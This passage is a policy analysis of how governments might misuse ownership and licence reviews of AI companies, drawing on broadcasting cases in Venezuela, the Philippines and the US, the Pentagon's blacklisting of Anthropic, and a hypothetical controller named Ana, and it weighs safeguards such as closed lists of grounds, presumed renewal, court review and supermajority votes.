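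In Ana's case the regulator could take away less. Until it reached a decision, it could limit her to the 35.7% of the votes she held before Ben left. She would lose only the increase that came from his departure, and investors who bought shares when nobody had a majority would still own part of a company without a majority holder.

The OpenAI Foundation would be harder to handle, because its control comes from the sole right to appoint directors. If a regulator suspended that right, nobody else could fill an empty seat. The law would have to specify in advance who would run the company during the suspension, for example by keeping the existing directors in place and barring them from changing the charter. Otherwise investors would be left with a company that had no clear controller.

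## Can a government use these reviews to punish owners it dislikes?

A regulator that can suspend an owner's votes can also threaten to, and the threat alone may lead an owner to do what a politician wants before any review begins. No government has yet had this power over the people who control AI companies. The closest evidence comes from broadcasters, which need the state's permission to operate and often criticise the politicians who grant it. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides one AI case. Officials in these cases were deciding on a licence, a purchase or a contract, not applying a fit-and-proper test, but they mostly objected to how the people in charge were running the company.

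### Refusing to renew

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) had broadcast in Venezuela since 1953 and had the country's largest audience. It used a public frequency under a concession that expired on May 27, 2007. In April 2002, a coup removed President Hugo Chávez for about two days. The main private channels, including RCTV, covered the government that replaced him uncritically and showed little of the protests supporting Chávez.

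Chávez soon began to warn the channels about their concessions, in statements the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later collected. In June 2006 he said he had ordered a review of television concessions, which would start to expire the following year. That December an interviewer asked him whether a channel's owners had the right to declare themselves enemies of the government. He replied that in that case the government had the right to decide whether to give them a concession. Four weeks later he announced that RCTV would not get a new one.

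The official decision, dated March 28, 2007, gave a different reason. The telecommunications minister wrote that the concession had expired and that the state wanted the frequency for a public channel, which he said would open the airwaves to more voices. RCTV had asked for the records of penalties against other stations, to show that it had never received one and that stations with penalties were still on the air. The minister refused, saying the decision was not a penalty. Because he treated it as an expiry, he did not have to prove that RCTV had done anything wrong.

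Four other stations' concessions expired on the same day as RCTV's, and the government renewed them all. One of them, Venevisión, had 27% of the audience, compared with RCTV's 28%, and covered almost the whole country. RCTV's lawyers argued that the only difference was that Venevisión had changed its editorial line. The government replied that RCTV's frequency reached furthest and was the cheapest to run.

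In June 2015 the court ruled that Venezuela had misused its power to silence a critic. It found that the government had decided not to renew RCTV's concession long before it expired, and that only one of the officials' many statements had mentioned opening up the airwaves. Venezuela could not rely on RCTV's conduct during the coup because it had never brought proceedings over it. The evidence of motive was unusually strong because Chávez had explained his reasons on television for years. A more discreet president could have made the same decision and left the court with very little evidence of motive.

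RCTV gained almost nothing from winning. Two days before the concession expired, Venezuela's Supreme Court gave the state the use of RCTV's transmitters and antennas for the new public channel. After that, RCTV could broadcast only by cable and satellite, according to CPJ's *Regional court orders Venezuela to reinstate RCTV on the air* (2015). The Inter-American Court ordered Venezuela to restore the concession and return the equipment, but the Supreme Court declared the judgment unenforceable, according to Martín's *Court Rules TV Network Shut Down by Chávez Must Be Reinstated* (2015).

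In the Philippines, a broadcaster needs a franchise from Congress. The 25-year franchise of ABS-CBN, the country's biggest network, lapsed on May 4, 2020, while its application for a new one was still pending. The telecommunications regulator ordered it off the air the next day, according to *House panel vote ‘kills’ ABS-CBN franchise bid*. The House committee on franchises rejected the application on July 10, by 70 votes to 11. Congress's inaction had therefore kept the network off the air for two months before any legislator had to vote against it. With a presumption of renewal, ABS-CBN would have kept broadcasting until Congress acted.

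A working group of three legislators had written a 40-page report for the committee after a dozen hearings. According to Rappler, it cited alleged foreign ownership and breaches of tax law as grounds for denying ABS-CBN a franchise, although one of the three, Stella Quimbo, added "I dissent" to her signature. According to the report, the decision had nothing to do with press freedom. *House TWG's report on denial of ABS-CBN's franchise bid* recounts that the report described a franchise as a privilege that the network did not deserve.

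The main evidence of a political motive is that President Rodrigo Duterte had threatened to shut the network down, and *House panel denies ABS-CBN franchise* (2020) describes the vote as carrying out that threat. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, blamed his supporters in Congress and called the vote a flagrant violation of the constitution, according to Pacific Media Watch's *Duterte’s congressional supporters seal Philippine TV network’s fate* (2020). The case is harder to judge than RCTV's because ABS-CBN got the hearings that RCTV never had, and because proving why 70 people voted the same way is difficult.

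ABS-CBN survived as a producer of programmes for other stations, and the Lopez family still controls it as its largest shareholder, but the company is much weaker. It lost 1.83 billion pesos in the first half of 2026, more than twice its loss a year earlier, according to Daily Tribune's *ABS-CBN seeks longer-term refinancing for loans* (2026). Its banks have repeatedly extended its loans, and it is selling about 6 billion pesos of new shares.

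Even this arrangement is now in doubt. In June 2026 the same House committee began to ask whether ABS-CBN, by showing its main programmes in prime time on licensed stations, had in effect become a broadcaster without its own licence, according to Daily Tribune's *House panel begins probe into broadcast blocktime* (2026).

### Approving a purchase

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consent before anyone takes control of a company that holds broadcast licences. This event trigger applied when the film company Skydance agreed to buy Paramount, the parent of the CBS network, for $8 billion. The buyers were mainly the family of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the commission accepted the application in September 2024. It opened a second round of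 public comment after the buyers decided that Ellison's son David would hold all the family's votes, so the trigger covered voting power as well as share ownership.

Meanwhile, President Trump was suing Paramount over how CBS's *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount settled in July 2025 for $16 million, which was to go to his future presidential library. Later that month, Skydance sent the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, letters about changes it would make at CBS, according to StreamTV Insider's *FCC greenlights $8B Paramount-Skydance deal*. The FCC approved the purchase on July 24, ten and a half months after accepting the application.

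Skydance promised to offer programming with a range of political viewpoints and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years, who would review complaints of bias at CBS and report to the company's president. It also promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and to support local news. None of these promises were about whether the Ellisons were fit to control a broadcaster.

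The FCC said the purchase did the public no material harm and brought benefits, including $1.5 billion of new capital. Carr said in a statement (FCC, 2025) that Americans no longer trusted the established news media and that the promises could help CBS win back that trust. A conservative law firm, the Center for American Rights, had asked for conditions on bias and hiring, so the FCC could say it was responding to concerns raised by a member of the public. In its order, the FCC called Trump's lawsuit unrelated to the review.

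Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, voted against approval. In her *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she accused the FCC of using its power to push Paramount into a private settlement and of imposing unprecedented controls on newsroom decisions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also called the conditions unprecedented in *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*.

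There is no public proof that anyone at the FCC asked for the settlement, but nobody may have needed to. Paramount's directors knew that the plaintiff had appointed the FCC's chairman and that the sale depended on the FCC. Verizon, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T made concessions too, agreeing to drop diversity programmes to get their deals approved, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026).

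### Blacklisting Anthropic

Anthropic's controllers have never needed government approval, so there was no approval for the Pentagon to reopen. But the power the Pentagon used against the company resembles ad hoc reopening, because an official chose both the target and the timing.

The Pentagon started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

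In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. No American company had publicly received this label before. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), the government said it acted because Anthropic had refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views. It also said Claude's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

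The courts ruled differently on the two designations. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked one of them on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. She held that the law behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not apply to a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In her view, it wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

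On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the reason. The judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They rejected its retaliation claim and treated the Pentagon's procedural lapses as harmless because a chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions.

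On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and no decision was public by early December. The second designation stays in force until the court or the Pentagon changes that. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the government traditionally used this power against hostile or compromised suppliers but can now use it against American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

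The Pentagon had a real interest, since an army needs to know what its software will refuse to do. It could have protected that interest by ending a $200 million contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further and restricted what other companies could use in their own defence work. A broadly worded ad hoc power lets officials choose the harsher response, and the appeals court's reading makes their motives harder to challenge.

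### Calling in ABC's licences early

American television stations have eight-year licences, so each owner should know years ahead when the FCC will next consider renewal. For the eight stations that the ABC network owns, the earliest renewal date was in 2028. But an FCC rule lets the commission require a station to apply for renewal early if it considers the application essential to an investigation. The FCC can therefore reopen reviews ad hoc within a system of periodic recertification.

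The commission used the rule against ABC on April 28, 2026, giving the eight stations until May 28 to apply. A day earlier, Trump had called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, the host of one of its comedy shows, over a sketch about Trump's wife. The FCC instead cited its investigation, begun in March 2025, into whether ABC's parent company, Disney, discriminated by race and gender in its diversity programmes, and Carr accused Disney of stalling. ABC answered that it had already handed over 11,000 pages and heard no complaint, according to TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years.

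Carr denied a political motive, but the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobby group, complained that the order created uncertainty for every broadcaster, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). ABC's stations applied under protest, and Disney sued in August. At a hearing in October, its lawyer compared waiting for the FCC's decision to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026).

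On November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, ordered the FCC to stop the early reviews while the lawsuit continues. *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that she found Disney would probably prove retaliation. According to the fullest account of her opinion, Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026), she relied on the timing of the order, Carr's repeated public support for Trump's complaints, and the FCC's choice of its "harshest" tool when it admitted there were other ways to order a hearing. Much of this evidence came from the officials themselves, as in RCTV's case.

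The order is narrow. AliKhan declined to ban informal threats outside the renewal proceedings because Disney had not said what those threats might be. The FCC can also continue its other investigations of ABC. It had until December 2 to report on how it was complying. It says the ruling is wrong and that it will keep using its authority over broadcasters.

### How much leverage each power gives

All three kinds of review can apply to an owner the government dislikes, but they differ in who chooses the timing and what the owner could lose. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many owners a government would get to review during a four-year term.

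| Power | Who chooses the moment | What the owner can lose | Owners reviewed in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal every two years | The calendar | What she already has | All, twice |
| Renewal every five years | The calendar | What she already has | 80% |
| Renewal every ten years | The calendar | What she already has | 40% |
| Event triggers | Usually the owner | Usually the deal she wants | About 59% |
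| Ad hoc reopening | The government | What she already has | As many as it likes |

The renewal rows are based on the assumption that the regulator spreads its reviews evenly over the cycle. The trigger row uses the earlier rates for ten AI companies, with an event every two and a quarter years at each of the three leaders and every six years at each of the others. If events come at random and *m* is the average number of years between them, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − *e*^(−4/*m*). That gives 83% for each leader and 49% for each of the others, an average of 59% across the ten.

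With a good list of triggers, a government would get about as many chances to punish the owners of leading AI companies as it would with a review every five years. Fast-growing AI companies keep issuing shares and rearranging their boards, and these changes could trigger reviews. People who worry about political misuse tend to prefer triggers because they reach fewer owners, which is true of companies where little changes.

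A known renewal date also gives a government leverage long before it arrives. Chávez was already using the 2007 date as a warning in 2006. If a government has ad hoc power, it can act at any time, so the owner can never be sure that the danger has passed. ABC's position was nearly as bad because the FCC could change its renewal date.

### Threats without a refusal

Of the companies discussed here, only RCTV and ABS-CBN were refused renewal. The others came under pressure, and some gave way. After Kimmel made remarks about Trump and his supporters in September 2025, Carr said that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way" and that otherwise the FCC would have more work to do. ABC took the show off the air that evening but brought it back within a week.

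In February 2026 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether *The View*, an ABC talk show, was breaking the rule that stations must give rival candidates equal airtime. No candidate has appeared on the show since, according to a Disney declaration that AliKhan cited. For every political guest, ABC now considers whether the FCC might later hold the booking against its licences. ABC also put an interview with the candidate James Talarico on YouTube instead of broadcasting it, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*.

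A review that opens for one reason can also expand to cover others. The ABC renewals were supposed to be about workplace discrimination. After ABC streamed a speech by Trump in July instead of televising it, Carr said the FCC was looking into that decision as part of the renewals.

Venezuela's refusal to renew RCTV's licence probably affected other channels too. In June 2006 the communications minister said that some channels had changed their news coverage since the coup and others had not. His audience could tell which ones the government preferred. A channel that changes its coverage to please the government rarely leaves a record of doing so, and if it drops a programme, it can always blame low ratings. Counting refusals therefore understates the danger of such a power.

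An AI company's owner who expects a review might drop a restriction on military use, hire someone the government likes, or keep quiet about a bill. There is no direct evidence of this, because nobody has had to pass such a review. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use despite being blacklisted by the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could only take away business. The founders might have found it harder to hold out if their control of the company had been at risk.

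### Are triggers safer?

The best argument for triggers is that an owner can usually keep what she has by doing nothing. If the FCC had refused the Skydance deal, Paramount's existing owners would have kept the company. RCTV, by contrast, faced review only because its broadcasting concession was expiring. Triggers also make it harder for officials to pick a target, since they have to wait for an owner to do something that the rules list as a trigger.

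This argument is weaker for companies that need money, because a delay alone can do serious damage, as it did at K-Bank. Some events are also outside the owner's control, as Ben's departure was outside Ana's.

If the United States had required approval before anyone could pass 50% of the votes in an AI company, Anthropic's founders would have needed the Trump administration's consent for the special share that gave them 50.1% when the company listed on November 19, 2026. The day before, the administration was asking the appeals court not to reopen Anthropic's case. Officials could have offered to approve the share if the company dropped its restrictions on surveillance and weapons. An event trigger would have given the government this leverage when the founders most needed an answer, while a scheduled review would have come only after the listing.

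They could still have refused the bargain and listed without the special share, which would have been better than losing control they already had. But a quarrel over a defence contract would then have changed who runs the company.

Another weakness of triggers is that the owner may not want to complain. Disney and Anthropic went to court because the government was taking something away from them. Skydance got its purchase, so it had reason to keep its promises quietly rather than ask a judge whether the FCC could demand them. Gomez wrote that the FCC had similarly "buried" the results of private negotiations with Verizon and T-Mobile. Court records will therefore show the worst uses of renewal and ad hoc powers, while deals made under triggers go mostly unexamined.

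Some owners who sued got help from the courts quickly. Anthropic won its first ruling about three weeks after the designations, and ABC won its injunction seven months after the FCC's order. Both had a constitutional right to free speech, judges willing to enforce it, and enough money for a long lawsuit. Not every controller will have all three. It is also unclear whether a court would treat a decision about who may hold 51% of the votes as a matter of speech.

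### Owners whom nobody reviews

A law with triggers alone has the opposite problem, because an owner who never sets one off is never reviewed. Elon Musk, for example, could keep his majority at SpaceX indefinitely without anyone's approval. Korea originally introduced its reviews to address this problem. Unfit owners are also the most likely to study the list of triggers and avoid them.

Governments can misuse these powers by being lenient as well as by being harsh. If only some owners need approval, officials can obstruct a critic's deal, readily approve a friend's, and leave everyone else alone. An ad hoc power to open reviews makes this even easier, because a decision not to open one usually produces no document for anyone to challenge.

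A schedule at least forces the government to decide about every owner, so outsiders can compare its decisions. Venezuela had to rule on RCTV and Venevisión at the same time, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which took the case to the court, relied on the contrast between the two decisions. Critics of the FCC likewise complain that it ignored programmes on other networks that resembled ABC's. They have less evidence, because the FCC did not call in the other networks' licences and so never had to explain why those owners deserved theirs.

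This advantage would be smaller for AI companies. RCTV and Venevisión were both private national channels with almost the same audience. No two leading AI companies have the same control structure, so a government that wanted to approve one and reject another could easily find a difference to cite.

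## Which safeguards would make political misuse harder?

Comparing how officials treat different owners can expose a biased decision only after it has been made. A law can protect owners earlier by limiting the reasons officials may use, setting out what happens to an owner while her case is open, and specifying who decides it. Nearly all of these protections also give an unfit owner more time in charge.

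### Listed grounds and open tests

Under a closed list, only the listed facts can disqualify an owner. Korea's list of financial and competition offences is close to this. Under an open test, a regulator judges something broader, such as character or the public interest. On May 28, 2026, the deadline for ABC's eight stations to apply for early renewal, the FCC (2026) published a notice reminding all broadcasters that character is among the important factors in deciding who may keep a licence. The FCC also called its authority a "supple instrument", an old Supreme Court phrase.

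If a law lists the facts that justify a review, a judge can check whether the listed fact is true, whereas an open test lets an official who has already chosen a target find a reason afterwards. The wording of the law matters, as Anthropic found when one court interpreted a law that refers to an "adversary" and another court interpreted a law that refers to "any person".

But a closed list still leaves room for misuse if any item on it is vague. One part of the FCC's renewal test is whether a station has seriously broken the commission's rules, and the FCC also polices "news distortion", a vague term. A government that controls prosecutors can also try to get an owner convicted of a listed offence. Counting only final convictions makes that harder, but a final judgment can come years after the offence, as Kangwon's did. A closed list could also miss an owner who ignored every safety warning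 at an AI company, because that might not break any listed law.

### The American presumption of renewal

Until 1996, a rival could apply for an American broadcaster's channel when the licence came up for renewal, and the FCC would compare the two. Few owners lost their licences, but the contests required a lot of legal work and were open to abuse. In September 1972 President Nixon predicted, on one of his secret recordings, that *The Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its parent company had television licences to renew. Within months, groups that included some of his supporters had applied for the company's two Florida stations, but the company kept both.

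The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended these contests and allowed eight-year licences. Under section 309(k) of the communications law, as published on govinfo, the FCC "shall grant" a renewal if it finds that the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations, and has no pattern of smaller ones amounting to abuse. The FCC cannot consider whether someone else would do better. It can refuse only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a lesser penalty.

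This is weaker than a full presumption of renewal, because the FCC's duty to renew arises only after it finds that the station served the public interest. Gomez (2026) says the FCC bears the burden of proof at every stage, but section 309(e) puts the burden at the hearing on the applicant. The exception is issues that an objector raised, where the FCC decides who bears it. To revoke a licence before it expires, the FCC has to prove its case. A hostile commission therefore has a reason to wait for the renewal or, as with ABC, to bring it forward.

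Refusals have been very rare since 1996, though there seems to be no official count, and no station owned by a major network appears to have lost its licence this way. That could mean that the protection works, or that renewal has become a formality. The process is also slow. In January 2007 a woman died after a water-drinking contest held by the Sacramento radio station KDND. The FCC sent the station's renewal to a hearing in October 2016, and the owner, Entercom, gave up the licence the following February, ten years after the death.

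### Staying in place while officials decide

Section 558(c) of title 5, part of the general law on how federal agencies work, keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency has decided on a "timely and sufficient" renewal application. Broadcasting law goes further, and in its defence against Disney's lawsuit the FCC (2026) told the court that ABC's stations could keep broadcasting through the renewal process, any hearing and any court challenge, even if it refused to renew their licences. A rule like this could have helped ABS-CBN, which went off the air while its application was still pending.

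The word "sufficient" is a weak point because an official can keep finding something missing from the application. A bigger problem is that the rule protects a company's licence but doesn't shield the company from pressure. The FCC argued that Disney had suffered little harm because its stations were still on the air. Judge AliKhan disagreed and treated a campaign of retaliation as an irreparable injury in itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses*.

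The pressure could also have lasted for years. A companion provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 307*, bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than thirty days before the old licence expires. Under a literal reading, the FCC could have refused to renew the licences of ABC's stations after an early review in 2026 but could not have renewed them before 2028. The FCC told the court it would grant the applications if they met the criteria, so it may read the provision differently.

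If owners keep control while a review is pending, an unfit owner benefits from delay, because every month spent arguing about documents is another month in control. Under Finkelstein's plan for Crown, the casino would instead lose its licence if time ran out, but a government could use the same rule to remove a critic by letting the deadline pass.

### Court review before the decision takes effect

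RCTV won its case eight years after it lost its channel. Court review protects owners much better if the decision doesn't take effect until the judges have ruled. In Korea, judges decide case by case whether to suspend an order to sell shares. They refused to suspend the order against Lee Ho-jin but partially suspended the one against Sangsangin. American courts generally make a similar choice, weighing the owner's chance of winning, the harm she would suffer in the meantime, the harm to others and the public interest. American broadcasters don't have to ask for a suspension, because their licences continue automatically while their cases are pending.

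Disney had to fight for the right to go to court. The FCC argued that Congress had sent disputes about its orders to the appeals courts, and that Disney was trying to stop a review before the agency had seen the evidence. AliKhan refused to dismiss the case, as Lindsay reported. If she had agreed with the FCC, ABC would probably have had to wait for the reviews to end before challenging them. An AI law could prevent that dispute by letting an owner challenge the opening of a review as well as its result. Carr has said the commission will appeal and is moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

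Automatically suspending a refusal during a court challenge would leave a dangerous controller in place for as long as her lawyers could prolong the case. One compromise is to suspend every refusal automatically but let the government ask a judge to lift the suspension if it can prove an immediate danger.

### Proving a motive

American owners can also argue that a review punishes them for speech. The leading recent case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), involved the New York Department of Financial Services, which will soon collect AI companies' ownership statements. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that the department's head, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018, after a school shooting, and offered to go easy on other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties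 to the NRA.

The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to cut ties with it, but may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing the group's speech. Some of the NRA-backed insurance in the case was illegal, but the Court said this did not excuse coercion. So an owner who has committed a real violation can still have a retaliation claim.

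The Court decided only whether the claim could go ahead, so it took the NRA's account as true. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. By then, seven years after the meeting, no court had decided what she said there.

Motive is hard to prove in such a claim. The FCC argues that Disney must show the early renewals would not have happened "but for" hostility to ABC's speech, and says the real cause was Disney's poor cooperation with the discrimination inquiry. AliKhan found that Disney had shown causation "at this stage", according to Commander's *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (2026). She counted 11 occasions in two years when Trump publicly called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken this rhetoric as "his marching orders", according to IBTimes UK's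 *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026).

The timing of the FCC's order is one of Disney's best pieces of evidence. An owner facing a scheduled or triggered review couldn't use timing this way, because the law or an event would have determined when the review began, and a careful official would never have to explain why he started it.

### Smaller penalties

A regulator that can only approve or expel will tend to approve, as Victoria's did with Crown. Section 309(k) lets the FCC grant a renewal with conditions or for a shorter term, and the FCC can also impose fines. The Desk (2026) describes a small case in which SPB, the company behind the station WABG, agreed to pay $1,000 to settle an investigation. The FCC had reduced the sum because SPB could not afford more. The station's renewal could then go ahead.

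Unlike most of these safeguards, graduated remedies speed up action against a somewhat unfit owner. They are also easier to abuse, since a modest condition attracts less attention than a refusal. Skydance's promises about political viewpoints at CBS show what a government can get without refusing anything. A shorter renewal also subjects a critic to another review sooner. A law could limit such abuse by requiring each penalty to address the violation that the regulator has proved.

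### Who decides

A minister can act quickly and voters know whom to blame, but a minister is also the person most likely to have been criticised. In Venezuela, the telecommunications minister signed the decision against RCTV after the president had announced it. Elected attorneys general, such as those of California and Delaware, do not owe their jobs to a president or governor, but suing or sparing a famous AI company may help them win elections.

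Americans have usually answered this problem with an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms and by law can be dismissed only for good cause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that an agency uses this power when it enforces an act of Congress against private parties, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss the agency's leaders at will.

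The ruling directly covers one commission, but dozens of others, including FERC, have similar protections that now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A federal commission that vetted AI controllers would be enforcing an act of Congress against private parties, so a president could presumably dismiss members for renewing a critic's approval. The ruling may also affect the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies. When Gomez wrote, two months before the decision, she was counting on one of these judges as a barrier to any refusal of ABC's licences.

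The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the exception so far. On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. Giving AI reviews to the Federal Reserve would be a risky way around *Slaughter* because, as the dissenting justices pointed out, nobody knows how far the bank can move from its traditional role and keep the exemption.

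Congress can still set procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, or a supermajority rule that would force the president's party to win over a member from the other side. The table assumes a five-seat commission on which the president's party may hold three seats.

| Members in office | Can the president's party refuse a renewal alone by simple majority? | Can it if refusal takes four votes? |
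|---|---|---|
| 3 from his party, 2 others | Yes | No |
| 3 from his party, no others | Yes | No |
| 2 from his party, 1 other (the FCC in November 2026) | Yes | No |
| 3 from his party, 2 friendly replacements | Yes | Yes |

In the second and third rows, nobody can get four votes, so the commission cannot refuse anyone. This protects a critic of the president only if the law renews approvals by default. Otherwise, a president could dismiss two members, leave their seats empty and let the critic's approval lapse. But default renewal would also let an unfit ally of the president keep an approval while the seats were empty. The outcome in the last row is harder to bring about, because the Senate would have to confirm the replacements.

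*Slaughter* is about the president's powers, so a state could still protect its own commissioners. Alternatively, the regulator could bring the case and a court could decide it. A president cannot dismiss a federal judge, and the government would have to produce its evidence in public. But courts are slow, and a judge cannot act against an owner the government chooses not to take to court.

### Ana's two-year review

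Suppose Ana's company builds frontier AI models and a federal law requires her to renew her approval every two years. In January she criticises the government's plans for AI surveillance. In February a White House adviser says on television that people like her should not control this technology. Her approval expires on June 30. The law sets a closed list of grounds for refusal, presumes renewal, keeps her approval in force during the review, automatically suspends a refusal, and provides graduated remedies. A five-member commission decides by simple majority.

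In March, officials ask Ana for her tax records and her messages to journalists. She refuses to hand over the messages, and the closed list of grounds helps her because none of them concerns journalists. But the list won't help if it includes "not cooperating with the regulator", as it probably would. The FCC has complained that Disney did not cooperate. A better rule would count a refusal against Ana only after a judge had ordered her to answer.

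By May the officials have found that Ana's company reported an investor's voting agreement 12 days late. Under an open test, they could treat the late notice and a clumsy explanation as a lack of honesty. Under the list, one late notice is not a ground for refusal, and the presumption means Ana does not have to show that she is trustworthy. But if the list did include late notices, the presumption would hardly help her, because the officials could easily prove this one. She could then argue only that other companies were late too and kept their approvals. To do that she would need the regulator to publish its decisions, and with only ten companies there may be no comparable case.

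The regulator makes no decision by June 30. Continuation lets Ana keep her 53% of the votes, but it does not help her company raise money, because investors want to know who will be in charge next year. She also cancels a speech she had planned for July. A court cannot suspend a refusal because the regulator has not issued one. A deadline, such as automatic renewal after 90 days, would help, but an understaffed regulator would then sometimes renew an unfit owner by accident.

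In October the commission offers her a one-year renewal if she accepts an outside monitor who will report on the political balance of her company's models. The graduated remedies work against her here. A late notice might justify a fine, and if she went to court, a rule tying penalties to violations would block the monitor. But she may well accept the monitor anyway to finish the funding round. Requiring a judge to approve settlements would at least ensure that someone outside the commission reviews the deal.

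If Ana says no, the commission votes 3–2 to refuse renewal. Requiring four votes would have prevented this. Without that requirement, she sues, and the refusal has no effect until the court rules. The closed list of grounds matters most at this stage, because the judge can start by asking whether a listed ground exists. If none does, Ana wins without having to prove anyone's motives. If one does, she needs the adviser's television remark to prove a political motive, and she would not have that evidence if the adviser had been more careful.

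The same protections would apply if Ana really were unfit and had been secretly taking money from the company. If the review took six months, a hearing a year and the courts eighteen months, she would stay in control for three years, and her next two-year review would come due before the first had finished. These figures are invented, but Kangwon's dispute ran for three years and four months from the first order to the court's decision to cancel that order. Under the emergency route described earlier, a judge could quickly bar Ana from changing the charter or moving money, and leave the question of who should control the company for the full case.

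### The same company when Ben leaves

Under an event trigger, Ana has no approval that comes up for renewal, so officials have nothing to decide after her January speech or the adviser's remark. When Ben quits in May, she needs consent for the majority that his departure would give her.

She has less to lose, because a refusal would leave her with the 35.7% of the votes she held before. However, the presumption of renewal no longer helps her, because there is nothing to renew. American broadcasting law also treats renewals and sales differently. The duty to renew in section 309(k) does not cover station sales, which the FCC can approve only if it finds that the public interest "will be served".

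Suspending a refusal to consent does little for her either, because she would still have no consent, whereas suspending a refusal to renew leaves the old approval in force. She would need the judge to order the commission to approve her or to decide again, which courts are more reluctant to do. The closed list would still help by limiting the reasons for refusal. The four-vote rule would also help, provided that consent followed automatically when the commission failed to refuse.

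Delay also now works against Ana. In the two-year review, she stayed in control while a case was open, so if she was unfit, she gained from every adjournment. Now she cannot use the extra votes until the commission answers, and officials who dislike her can take their time. If she is stealing from the company, the wait is useful, although she keeps the 35.7% and the chief executive's job in the meantime. If she has only given a speech, the most valuable safeguard is a deadline for the commission's answer.
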